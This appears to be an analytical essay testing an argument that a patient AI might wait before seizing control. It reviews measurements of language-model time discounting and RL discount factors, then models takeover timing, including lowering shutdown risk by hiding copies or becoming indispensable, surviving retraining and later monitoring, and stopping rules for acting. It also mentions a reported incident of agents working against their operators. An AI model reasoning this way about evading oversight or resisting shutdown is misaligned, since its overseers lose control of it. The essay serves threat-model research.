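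Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the questions, with a median *k* of 0.018. By this measure, a sum loses half its value in about 56 days, and the model is less patient than the human controls. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only eight questions, with a median *k* of 0.057, which means a sum loses half its value in about 18 days. The questionnaire had put these half-lives at 400 and 625 days for the same two models.

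Asking the models to reason before they answered made some of this worse. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in a week, partly because of possible inflation, and still took the $31 when the later sum reached $620. In the heroin role, it turned down $924 in 160 days for $47 today, then accepted $925, though it gave nearly the same argument for immediate money both times. The heroin role had raised *k* by a factor of about 1.6 on the questionnaire, not far from the doubling in people. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned aloud in that role, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original questions, explaining that waiting might help its recovery. It also agreed to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once.

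Larger models do better on some tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put 960 investment questions to each of 30 models, offering $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Many of the questions stated a time horizon. With a two-year horizon, the six-month option is the only sensible choice because the other pays out too late. At horizons of one to five years, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the six-month option almost every time. The version of Qwen3-4B that the team studied most closely mainly picked whichever option was listed first.

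Offered $20,000 in six months or $100,000 in ten years, with no stated horizon, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum 94 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94 per cent of the time when it came second in the question but 17 per cent when it came first, which is hardly a preference. Even consistent answers are weak evidence of how a model would treat long plans. Waiting for the larger sum earns about 18 per cent a year, so a model that chooses it might discount the future at 15 per cent a year or not at all, and those two rates would lead to very different behaviour over a century.

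### Other measurements

Other tests have given conflicting results, even on whether models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) covered delays from one month to 50 years and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than humans do. Those models are now old, and the 2026 questionnaire used a different test as well as different models, so the gap between the two results doesn't show that models have become more patient.

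In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums one to 60 months later. They estimated how large the later sum had to be for a model to value both options equally, and fitted curves to the results. A hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve (geometric discounting) matched them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fit larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value.

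The shape of the curve alone doesn't support that conclusion. The weight a hyperbolic curve gives to distant dates depends on *k*. The human controls in the heroin study also discount hyperbolically, and on their fitted curve a reward delayed by a century keeps only 0.2 per cent of its immediate value. The longest delay tested for GPT-4o was five years, so extending its curve beyond that is a guess.

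Mazeika and colleagues also left out of their main analysis any models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. This matters more if such models are common. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found several that showed no orderly discounting at all, including some that reason at length before they answer. The reasoning models followed the basic rules of rational choice more often than the others did, for example by preferring A to C if they preferred A to B and B to C, so general inconsistency doesn't explain the result. The paper still lists a limited grasp of how money loses value over time among the ways these models differ from people. No value of ρ correctly describes a model that lacks orderly discounting, so the first premise is neither true nor false of it.

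### What one model represents internally

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for time preference inside their version of Qwen3-4B as well as in its answers. The model passes text through 36 layers of calculation. They trained simple classifiers to tell short-term from long-term content using only the numbers inside a layer, and the classifier at the best layer was right 99 per cent of the time. In another test, they copied part of the model's internal state from one run into another to see whether its choice changed. The various methods pointed to the upper half of the model, especially a component in layer 24 that moves information between words.

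In that region, time horizons were arranged roughly in order, from seconds to centuries. Just before the model began its reply, this graded information became a preference for either the sooner or the later option. The team could shift that preference by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state at layer 22. This raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, although larger adjustments damaged the text the model produced.

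This small model can tell a century from a decade, and something in it links that distinction to its choices, but that is different from caring about what happens over a century. The same region also held information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated, so it is not dedicated to patience. If the result carries over to larger models, the method might eventually detect a far-sighted preference that a model doesn't state, but nobody has shown that it does.

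### What a choice about money can show

A language model has no use for money, so its choice between two sums depends on whose preferences it adopts. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model that was offered 20 cents in four weeks or a shrinking amount in one week. The model switched to the 20 cents when the earlier amount fell to 16 cents, and its explanation was that this reflected how people balance time and value, often by discounting hyperbolically. In effect, it was describing the usual result of an experiment covered in its training data. A hyperbolic curve in a model's answers may therefore summarize what people have written about themselves.

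Some tests ask the model for advice. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), the prompt describes an offer made to the user and asks what the user should choose. A sensible adviser wouldn't base the answer on their own impatience. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues studied such advice on a much larger scale. They had 1,000 American adults write requests for help with saving and investing, sent versions of these to GPT-5.2, and simulated people who followed the advice throughout their lives. In a standard economic model, the discount factor that best fits the advice is 1.034 a year, which would mean that each year counts for more than the one before.

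Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's financial advice relies on rules of thumb, including round-number savings rates and fixed withdrawals in retirement, and that people who followed it would die with too much unspent. An economist who sees someone oversave infers great patience, but GPT-5.2 may recommend oversaving only because financial writing tells people to save. Its advice is therefore poor evidence that it gives more weight to the year 2300 than to today.

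Such answers are weak evidence for or against the first premise. A model could give a conventional reply about $85 and still attach full weight to a different kind of outcome three centuries away. It could also sound endlessly patient but have no lasting goals. A model hiding far-reaching goals would have a reason to give whatever answer reassured its testers. These studies do show that a questionnaire is not a reliable way to infer a stable ρ, since changing the order of two options is enough to reverse some models' choices.

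### An agent in a marshmallow test

A better test would be to watch what models do over time. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or get two by waiting. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each of 20 simulated minutes, an agent either waited or ate. Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting all 20 minutes earned two.

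Over 19,200 runs, 75.9 per cent of the agents waited to the end, and about half of those that gave in did so at the very start. The character that the researchers assigned had the strongest influence. The odds of eating in any given minute were about 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult. Nearly all the agents that were assigned neither an age nor a craving for sweets waited. Manakina and colleagues found that agents gave in more often when they could see what others did, and when they had to question themselves before each decision.

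Having these agents act repeatedly is an improvement on giving them a questionnaire, but they don't actually wait. The prompt only states that another minute has passed, and the whole test may take seconds of computing. An agent loses nothing by holding out and gets twice the points at the end, so even one with a steep discount rate would do best to wait. The near-perfect score of the agents without a character therefore doesn't show whether they are patient or simply choose the larger reward.

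### What training rewards

Behaviour gives little evidence of whether present systems discount the future, but the training process might give more. Language models first learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Nothing in this stage rewards a model for bringing about later events, so any time preference it produces comes from imitating people. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model's response to a prompt is usually one episode, with each token as a time step and the reward given at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

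Developers rarely discount the reward used to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, finds that nearly all frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. Every episode has to end, so the total reward stays finite without discounting. A γ below 1 would also favour short responses, because each extra token would shrink the final reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts a typical episode at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens for a reasoning problem, and at 100,000 to a million for an agent that uses tools over ten to a hundred or more turns. With a γ of 0.9999 per token, a reward 100,000 tokens away would keep less than 1/20,000 of its weight.

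Some training methods do discount future rewards. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting on purpose, and on average its models gave shorter answers without losing accuracy. Other methods discount by the turn, where a turn is one action by the agent and the response to it. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does this to give early and late turns different credit.

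Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents on errands across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others, and compared a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 per turn with a γ of 1, which means no discounting. Removing the discount raised the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Under discounting, the two smaller models had learned to use fewer turns, and the failures were mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns. Results varied a good deal between training runs, and other environments might give smaller gaps. Still, a company that wants agents to finish long jobs has a commercial reason to leave discounting out.

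Even when developers discount future rewards, they do so by token or turn rather than by elapsed time. An instruction that runs for a second and one to wait a month can each take one turn. Such training teaches an agent to take few steps, but gives it no reason to finish by a particular date unless the task itself has a deadline.

The training signal is still not patient in the sense of the first premise, because with a γ of 1 and a definite end it has the same form as the fixed lifetime described earlier. The agent that moved the alarm gets its reward when the settings are correct and nothing more if the alarm rings the next morning.

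### Goals that reach past the episode

A model's goals need not have the same time limits as its reward. Suppose developers train a model to repair security flaws in software, and each episode ends when the repaired program passes its tests. The model might learn the goal of passing the tests, which is complete when the episode ends. Or it might learn the goal of keeping the software secure, which has no end date because somebody could still undermine that security in 50 years. Both goals earn the same reward in every training episode, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns.

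People state most of their aims without an end date, and a model learns its concepts from their writing, which is some reason to think that a learned goal could outlast the training episode. But the lack of an end date doesn't determine how much weight the model gives to security in 50 years compared with security today. Training that never spans 50 years would not correct that weight in either direction.

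A learned goal can also cover much less than the reward does. The same survey of training methods describes an agent rewarded for collecting items and winning a boat race. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. If Christiano is right that present models mostly pursue high scores, the first premise fails for most of them because their goals end with the task, whatever their discount rate within an episode.

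Language models also differ from patient humans in that they do no computing between calls, so they don't experience the wait. This doesn't settle whether they have a pure time preference, meaning that they value outcomes less merely because they come later. Something else has to start a model again after a wait, and its plan has to survive in stored notes, in the model's parameters or in its tendency to reach the same conclusion each time.

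### Patience and competence

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's *task horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Despite its name, this widely quoted measure doesn't show whether a model discounts the future. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart METR published in May 2026, lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than 16 hours.

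The 16 hours are human working time. A model may finish such a task much faster, and the figure doesn't measure how far ahead outcomes matter to it. A highly competent model could have goals that end with the current job, while a weak one might care about the year 2500 without being able to affect it. Task horizons are relevant to the fourth premise, that the system can carry out its plan. They are an awkward guide even there, because a plan to behave well for 40 years and then act isn't a 40-year task in METR's sense and may involve very little work beyond what the system's users ask of it.

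The unauthorised behaviour that developers reported in 2026 doesn't settle whether present AI systems discount the future either. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR's investigation suggests that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, an aim that would become pointless once the evaluation ended. The episode shows that agents can work together against their operators' wishes for days, but it isn't evidence that any of them would pursue an aim for years.

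The lack of reported cases of AI systems waiting to act is not evidence that they wouldn't wait. Incident reports cover systems that act quickly and would miss one that planned to act later. Developers also tend to replace their leading models within months, so nobody has observed one long enough to see it wait.

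## What an agent loses by waiting

A system that gives outcomes in 2300 as much weight as outcomes today can still lose by waiting until then to act. The argument's second premise is that this loss is small. The size of the loss depends on the kind of goal the system has and on what might happen to the system and its resources before it acts.

### Four kinds of goal

Some goals require an agent to bring about a state only once. The goal of Turner's theorem-prover is for a proof of a conjecture to exist, and a proof written in 2126 would settle the conjecture as well as one written in 2026. A century's delay would hinder this goal only if it made the proof less likely ever to exist.

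Other goals are to make some total as large as possible. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines the utility of its theoretical agent as the sum of all its future rewards. Suppose a system's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. If it is certain to stop in 1,000 years, it loses a tenth of the digits by sitting idle for a century. If energy limits the total instead, it loses only the energy that goes to waste during that century.

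An agent may also value something it receives continuously for as long as it runs. Suppose a system will run for 1,000 years and values each year by how much reward it receives. If it took control, it could fix its reward counter at the maximum. While it waits, it receives ordinary rewards for honest work. If these come to 90 per cent of the maximum, it loses ten years' worth of full reward by waiting a century, or 1 per cent of the most it could have had. If honest work brings it no reward, it loses 10 per cent. Such a system loses less by waiting if its present position is already good by its own standard.

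Finally, some goals have a deadline. The telescope program has six weeks before its comet disappears, so it loses everything by waiting a century, although it may lose very little by missing one clear night.

### Adding up the losses

For a goal without a deadline, three things can reduce the value of a plan that takes longer. If the system has a pure time preference of ρ, each year of delay multiplies the value of success by 1 − ρ. If something may stop the system before the plan pays off, and the yearly chance of this is *h*, the delay also multiplies the value by 1 − *h*. This *h* is the *hazard rate*. And if a fraction *c* of the resources that the plan depends on disappears each year, there is a further factor of 1 − *c*. When all three numbers are small, the product is close to 1 minus their sum, so the *yearly loss rate* is

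*s* = ρ + *h* + *c*,

and a plan that pays off after *T* years keeps a fraction (1 − *s*)*ᵀ* of its value. With no time preference, a hazard of 2 per cent and a resource loss of 0.1 per cent, *s* is 2.1 per cent.

In the earlier choice between a 50 per cent chance of success today and a 90 per cent chance in 40 years, waiting is better if *s* is below about 1.5 per cent. If the better chance were 400 years away, *s* would have to be below 0.15 per cent. *h* excludes the danger of the attempt itself, because the 50 and 90 per cent already include it.

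An agent with a ρ of zero therefore still behaves as if it discounted the future, as economists know from research on saving. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied people who have to plan their spending without knowing when they will die. In his model, which Milevsky (2011) sets out in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, spending in a future year counts only if the consumer is still alive, and pure time preference reduces its value separately. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves out pure time preference, so its consumers discount a future enjoyment only by the probability that they will live to have it. If that probability falls by 1 per cent every year, they weight the future exactly as an immortal consumer with a ρ of 1 per cent would.

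A person's hazard rises with age. On the mortality curve that Milevsky uses, the yearly death rate is about 0.8 per cent at 65 and nearly 7 per cent at 85, so even people with no pure time preference would become less patient with age. If people came to depend on a machine, they might become less willing each year to switch it off. Its hazard would then fall, and it would become more patient without any change in its goals. This wouldn't make it inconsistent in Strotz's sense, because it could foresee the whole course of its hazard from the start.

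Hazard (*h*) and impatience (ρ) can produce identical weights, but only a high hazard gives an agent a reason to lower it. If an agent with a ρ of zero could cut its hazard from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, perhaps by hiding copies of itself or by making itself harder to do without, waiting 40 years for the 90 per cent chance would be worthwhile. Its operators can also change *h* by deciding how long to keep the system.

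### What could stop a machine that waits

The yearly probabilities of the dangers to a waiting machine roughly add up. Its operators may shut it down or change its goals by retraining it, a newer model may replace it, a rival system may seize what it needs, better monitoring may expose its plan, or its goals may drift without retraining. If each of these six dangers had a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent, *h* would be about 0.6 per cent and the plan would have a 55 per cent chance of surviving a century. If just one had a yearly probability of 20 per cent, the plan would almost certainly fail within a few decades and the other five would hardly matter.

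The best evidence is about replacement, and it suggests that the risk is very high. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to the news site El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5* (2026), and dropped the slightly older GPT-5.4 models from Codex, its coding product, at the end of August. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gives 14 October as the retirement date, less than six months after the model's release. A system with an even chance of being retired in each six-month period would have less than one chance in a million of lasting ten years.

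However, a model can still exist after it leaves ChatGPT. Business Today reports that developers can still use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's programming interface. A company can also keep a retired model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it had publicly released.

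Preserving a model's weights reduces the loss only if somebody runs the model again, and by then it may no longer have the accounts or position of trust its plan depended on. If its goal is to reach some state once, storage delays this for an unknown time, possibly forever, but if the goal has a deadline, storage may be as bad as deletion.

A successor can also carry out an agent's plan, which is why one of Bostrom's imagined AIs could be indifferent to its own termination. If the theorem-prover is replaced by a new model that also wants the proof to exist, it loses nothing it values, and the replacement adds little to *h*. A successor with a different goal is as much of an obstacle as a shutdown, and possibly a worse one, since it may compete for the same resources.

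The two goals have to be the same in a strict sense. Suppose one system's goal is to keep its own reward counter high, and its successor's goal is to keep *its* own counter high. Engineers might describe these as the same goal, but the old system gains nothing from the new one's success. A successor can't inherit a flow that counts only while its predecessor runs.

Even if each successor is likely to inherit the goal, waiting may not be worthwhile when replacements are frequent. With a new model every six months, a 40-year wait involves 80 replacements. If each successor has a 99 per cent chance of sharing the goal and continuing the plan, the plan has about a 45 per cent chance of surviving all 80, which reduces the 90 per cent chance of success to 40 per cent. The original system would do better to take its 50 per cent chance now. Waiting would be worthwhile only if each handover had at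 least a 99.3 per cent chance of success.

Nobody knows the real probability. Successive models from one company learn from much of the same text by similar methods, which might give them similar goals. But developers retrain and replace models to remove behaviour they dislike. A goal that leads to visible bad behaviour is therefore less likely to be passed on than one that stays hidden, and goals become harder to hide as monitoring improves.

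Monitoring is also the only danger that can apply to what an agent has already done. Developers who keep a model's weights and the records of its work can examine both again with tools that don't exist yet, so a system that conceals a plan in 2026 has to conceal it from investigators in 2040 as well. Preserving a retired model therefore makes its return possible but also keeps the evidence that could expose it.

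The second premise is almost certainly false for a present model that could act only for itself, because its expected time in service is so short. This is not very reassuring, since a system that would lose too much by waiting has a reason to act early. The premise is more plausible for a system whose successors would share its goal, or for one that controls its own computers and no longer depends on a company's product schedule.

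### When the hazard is uncertain

So far we have treated *h* as known, but no machine could know its yearly chance of being stopped over the next 500 years. This uncertainty makes the distant future count for more than one might expect.

Suppose an agent with a ρ of zero thinks that its hazard is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, with equal probability, and that the rate will stay constant. Its chance of surviving 500 years is 0.7 per cent at the higher rate and 61 per cent at the lower. Because the agent cares about its chance of still being there, it should give an outcome 500 years away the average of these two chances as its weight, which is about 31 per cent. Averaging the hazard rates instead, to 0.55 per cent a year, would give a weight of about 6 per cent, a fifth of the correct figure.

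| Years of delay | Survival at 1% a year | Survival at 0.1% a year | Average | Constant rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.45% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 18% | 0.17% |

The equivalent rate in the last column falls towards 0.1 per cent because the high-hazard case contributes less and less over longer periods. If the hazard is 1 per cent, the agent will almost certainly be gone after 500 years whatever it does now, so nearly all the value of a 500-year plan comes from the low-hazard case. This matters even if the low hazard is unlikely. If the agent gave it only one chance in a hundred, the weight at 500 years would be 1.3 per cent, but almost half of that would still come from the low-hazard case.

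Weitzman proved the general result for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He asked how governments should value the effects of climate change or radioactive waste in future centuries, when nobody knows what return investments will earn by then. He showed that they should average the discount factors of the different scenarios, not their rates. Each scenario's influence on the combined rate is then proportional to its probability multiplied by its discount factor. The discount factor of a high-rate scenario shrinks faster than that of a low-rate one, so its relative influence goes to zero over time and the combined rate approaches the lowest rate. Freeman, Groom and Pizer describe how Britain and France applied this idea by replacing a single constant discount rate with schedules of declining rates.

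In the same year, *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) reached a similar conclusion from biology. An animal that stores food may lose it to a thief, so it ought to value the store less the longer it has to wait. A known, constant risk of theft leads to geometric discounting, and Sozou showed that an unknown risk can lead to the hyperbolic curve that experimenters find in people and animals. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review that sets out his equations, shows that the match is exact when the chance of survival after *t* years, averaged over the hazard rates the agent thinks possible, is 1/(1 + *kt*). This happens if the probability density falls exponentially as the hazard rate rises, with a mean hazard of *k*. If that mean were 1 per cent a year, the agent would give an outcome 500 years away a weight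 of one sixth, whereas an agent certain that its hazard was 1 per cent would give it less than one hundredth.

An agent with no time preference and an uncertain hazard would give answers that fit the same hyperbolic curve, so the curve doesn't prove the inconsistency that Strotz described. Such an agent wouldn't need to change its mind later, because it learns from having survived. After a century without being stopped, the agent in the table should raise its probability for the low hazard from 50 to 71 per cent, and after 500 years to 99 per cent. Each uneventful century gives it more reason to think that another one will be safe, so it becomes more patient as it waits.

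This result is limited because it assumes that a safe case stays safe. A machine that had survived its first decades might still face a new government, a war or a much better detector. Weitzman makes the same point about interest rates. If they stay low for a very long time but not for ever, his conclusion holds for some centuries but fails over millennia. Even with an uncertain hazard, the agent in the table would still prefer a 31 per cent chance of success today to a plan guaranteed to work in 500 years if nothing stops it first.

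### What the universe loses each year

The last part of *s* is *c*, the share of useful resources that disappears with each year of delay. For a goal that can always use more resources, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, the largest estimates come from work on how much a civilisation could achieve by spreading through space.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space colonization. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ simulated people at once, so each century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ human lives. Even with biological people instead, and 10 billion of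 them around each star, the loss would exceed 10 trillion lives per second of delay.

Bostrom argued that this favours safety over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades removes only a tiny fraction of what a civilisation could do, whereas extinction removes all of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This reasoning requires a goal that adds up value across all possible lives and doesn't discount the future much. Like the heart patient in Bostrom's later paper, someone who cares only about people now alive has to put more weight on speed. So does a machine that cares only about what happens while it runs.

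In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how fast the reachable resources are shrinking. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Some 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. About three of them pass permanently out of reach each year, and the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years about 2 per cent. The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. The calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that the limits may not apply if the expansion turns out not to accelerate.

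A system that loses one part in 5 billion of what it could gain for each year it waits loses one part in 50 million over a century. Its chance of success would have to rise by the same proportion to make up for the delay, for example from 50 per cent to 50.000001 per cent. Any real precaution would raise it by more than that, so a system that has no time preference and faces no hazard while it waits would delay for a century to gain almost any improvement.

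The hazard changes this completely.

| Yearly loss rate *s* | Improvement that repays a century's delay | A 50% chance today would have to become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 5 billion (lost galaxies only) | 0.000002% | 50.000001% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 55.3% |
| 0.5% | 65% | 82.5% |
| 1% | 173% | More than 100%, which is impossible |

If a system has an even chance of success today, waiting a century is not worthwhile once *s* is above about 0.7 per cent, however much that chance improves. Even a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year causes the system a loss 5 million times as large as the loss of galaxies from waiting. The loss of cosmic resources is therefore a poor reason for a machine to hurry, and the second premise depends almost entirely on ρ and *h*.

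### Whether waiting can add resources

*c* can also be negative. If human industry grew by 3 per cent a year, it would be about 19 times as large after a century, and a system that took control then would begin with far more power stations and factories. But a system that took control earlier could expand industry itself. Growth under human management is a reason to wait only if it is faster than the system could achieve alone, or if the system needs people to build something it can't yet build.

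*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes a much larger gain from waiting. The paper proposes a possible explanation for why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Its *aestivation hypothesis* is that the aliens are asleep, as some animals sleep through a hot summer, because the universe is still too warm for efficient computing.

The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer needs to erase one unit of information. The limit is proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs the computer's waste heat. Eventually, the coldest absorber available everywhere will be the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, its temperature will stop falling at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Each unit of energy would then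 allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. At that point, the mass of the Earth could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if a civilisation used it now.

Sandberg and colleagues also considered the starlight that would go to waste in the meantime, which Bostrom had described as suns lighting and heating empty rooms. A typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into energy over its lifetime, so a civilisation able to convert matter into energy could let the stars burn and lose very little.

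The paper accepts that an agent in a dangerous environment should discount the future, and supposes that very old civilisations have removed most dangers. Waiting 1.4 trillion years would multiply the available computation by 10³⁰, but this is a gain of only about one part in 20 billion a year, so any known hazard above that rate would cancel it. If the hazard is uncertain, waiting can still look better. An agent that saw a one-in-a-million chance that it was almost perfectly safe could still expect about 10²⁴ times as much computation from waiting. By Weitzman's result, the agent would then risk everything on its least likely and most favourable case, which is a good reason to distrust expected value calculations about such enormous gains.

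A more direct objection is that the physics may be wrong. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the hypothesis depends on an unstated assumption that a computer has to send its waste into the background radiation. The computer could instead run an ideal engine between a hot object and a cold one, which would power the erasures and leave the disorder in the colder object. This uses up the *negentropy* of the two objects, the amount by which their disorder falls short of its maximum. One unit of negentropy erases one unit of information at any background temperature, so this supply can erase as much information today as in a trillion years.

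Using a simple model, Bennett and colleagues found that a civilisation gains by waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference and other imbalance within it. It would then get a great deal from its remaining heat by waiting until the background reached its lowest temperature, but almost nothing by spending that heat gradually as the background cooled. The model leaves out several features of the real universe, and they are unsure whether even this late advantage would survive in a more realistic one. Their conclusion applies to computing and equally to a civilisation that aims to arrange matter into some pattern, such as a work of art the size of a galaxy.

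Even if Sandberg and colleagues were right, their argument would not give an AI on Earth a reason to delay taking control of resources. The civilisations they describe expand first and then sleep, postponing only the use of the energy they have gathered. Bennett and colleagues give another reason to expand early. A civilisation can use even cold, inert matter to trap background radiation, and can exploit the trapped radiation once the radiation outside has cooled further.

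## When a patient agent would stop waiting

An agent that loses little by waiting still needs a reason to wait. The third premise gives it one, since a late start or a slow method is assumed to raise the chance of success. But that chance cannot rise above 100 per cent, so eventually the agent gains less from another year of waiting than it loses, and from then on it does better to act.

### The rule for felling a tree

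Suppose an agent gets one attempt, cares only about succeeding, and succeeds with probability *p*(*t*) if it waits *t* years first. Each year of delay costs it a fraction *s* of the plan's value, where *s* is the yearly loss rate. For small *s*, the fraction left after *t* years is close to e^(−*st*), where e is about 2.718, so the plan is worth

*V*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) × e^(−*st*).

Write *p*′(*t*) for the speed at which the chance is rising. By the product rule of calculus, the value of the plan changes at the rate

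*V*′(*t*) = [*p*′(*t*) − *s* × *p*(*t*)] × e^(−*st*).

This is positive as long as *p*′(*t*) is greater than *s* × *p*(*t*). The agent should therefore wait while *p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*), the proportional growth rate of the chance, is above *s*, and act when it falls to *s*. A chance that goes from 50 to 51 per cent in a year has grown by 2 per cent, so an agent with an *s* of 1 per cent would wait through that year, but one with an *s* of 3 per cent would not.

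Economists have used this rule for more than a century. According to HET Website's *Wicksell's Optimal Production Period*, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell applied it to wine that improves in the barrel and to growing timber. The owner should sell when the yearly growth in value has fallen to the rate of interest. Wicksell credited this condition to the English economist William Stanley Jevons. Fisher, in *The theory of interest*, compares felling a forest after nine years, for 900 cords of wood, with felling it after ten, for 1,000. The tenth year adds 100 cords to 900, or about 11 per cent, so an owner who could earn 5 per cent elsewhere should let the trees stand. Fisher would fell them when another year's growth adds only 5 per cent.

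Helmedag (2018), in *From 1849 Back To 1788*, calls this the "Jevons/Fisher" rule and notes that it applies to a single cultivation. A forester who intends to replant has a reason to fell earlier, because the old trees delay the next crop. The rule as given here also assumes that failure is final. An agent that could fail and try again would act earlier, because an early failure would do it less harm.

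### How long the wait would be

As an illustration, take

*p*(*t*) = 1 − 0.9e^(−0.05*t*).

The chance starts at 10 per cent, and the gap between it and certainty shrinks by about 5 per cent a year. The agent acts when *p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*) falls to *s*. This happens when its chance reaches 0.05/(0.05 + *s*), after a wait of 20 × ln[0.9 × (1 + 0.05/*s*)] years. Nobody has measured such a curve for any AI system, so these results illustrate the rule and are not predictions.

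| Yearly loss rate *s* | Years before the agent acts | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|
| 45% or more | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 6 | 33% |
| 2% | 23 | 71% |
| 1% | 34 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 77 | 98% |
| 1 part in 5 billion (lost galaxies only) | 385 | Over 99.9999% |

Once the agent has closed most of the gap, each tenfold cut in *s* adds only about 46 years to the wait. Even the system in the last row would act within four centuries, so patience alone does not produce a plan that lasts for millennia on this curve.

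The chance would also have to keep improving for a very long time. If it grew ten times more slowly, with 0.005 in place of 0.05, an agent with an *s* of 0.01 per cent would wait about 765 years and then act with a 98 per cent chance. But slower growth lengthens the wait only when *s* is small enough. An agent with an *s* of 1 per cent still waits longer, 60 years instead of 34, and acts with a 33 per cent chance. At an *s* of 10 per cent, the agent acts at once instead of waiting six years, because the chance improves too slowly to be worth waiting for. Very slow safety research shortens the best delay in Bostrom's launch model for the same reason.

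Whatever the shape of the curve, the agent should never wait longer than ln(1/*p*(0))/*s* years, where *p*(0) is its chance of success today. This is because waiting can multiply that chance by at most 1/*p*(0), which would make success certain. A system with a lower chance today could gain more by waiting, so its limit is longer. With an *s* of 1 per cent, the limit is 69 years for a system with an even chance today, 230 years for one with a 10 per cent chance, and 691 years for one with a chance of one in a thousand.

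### When the simple rule misleads

The rule finds the best date only if the chance of success grows at a steadily slowing rate, as it does in the illustration. Suppose instead that a system's chance stays at 10 per cent for 20 years, until people have built automated factories it could use, and then jumps to 90 per cent. The chance isn't growing today, so a system that looked only at the present rate would act immediately. But with an *s* of 2 per cent, an attempt in 20 years is worth 0.60, six times as much as an attempt today. A capable planner would compare all the later dates, so a system that seemed to gain nothing by waiting might be waiting for a particular event.

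The agent may also gain something while it waits. Suppose honest work brings it a yearly benefit *b*, measured as a fraction of what success is worth, and that a failed attempt would end this income. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as

*p*′(*t*) + *b* > *s* × *p*(*t*).

In the illustration, an agent with an *s* of 10 per cent and a *b* of 3 per cent waits 13 years instead of six, and acts when its chance of success is 53 per cent instead of 33. If *b* is larger than *s*, it never acts, because even certain success wouldn't make up for the income it gives up by acting.

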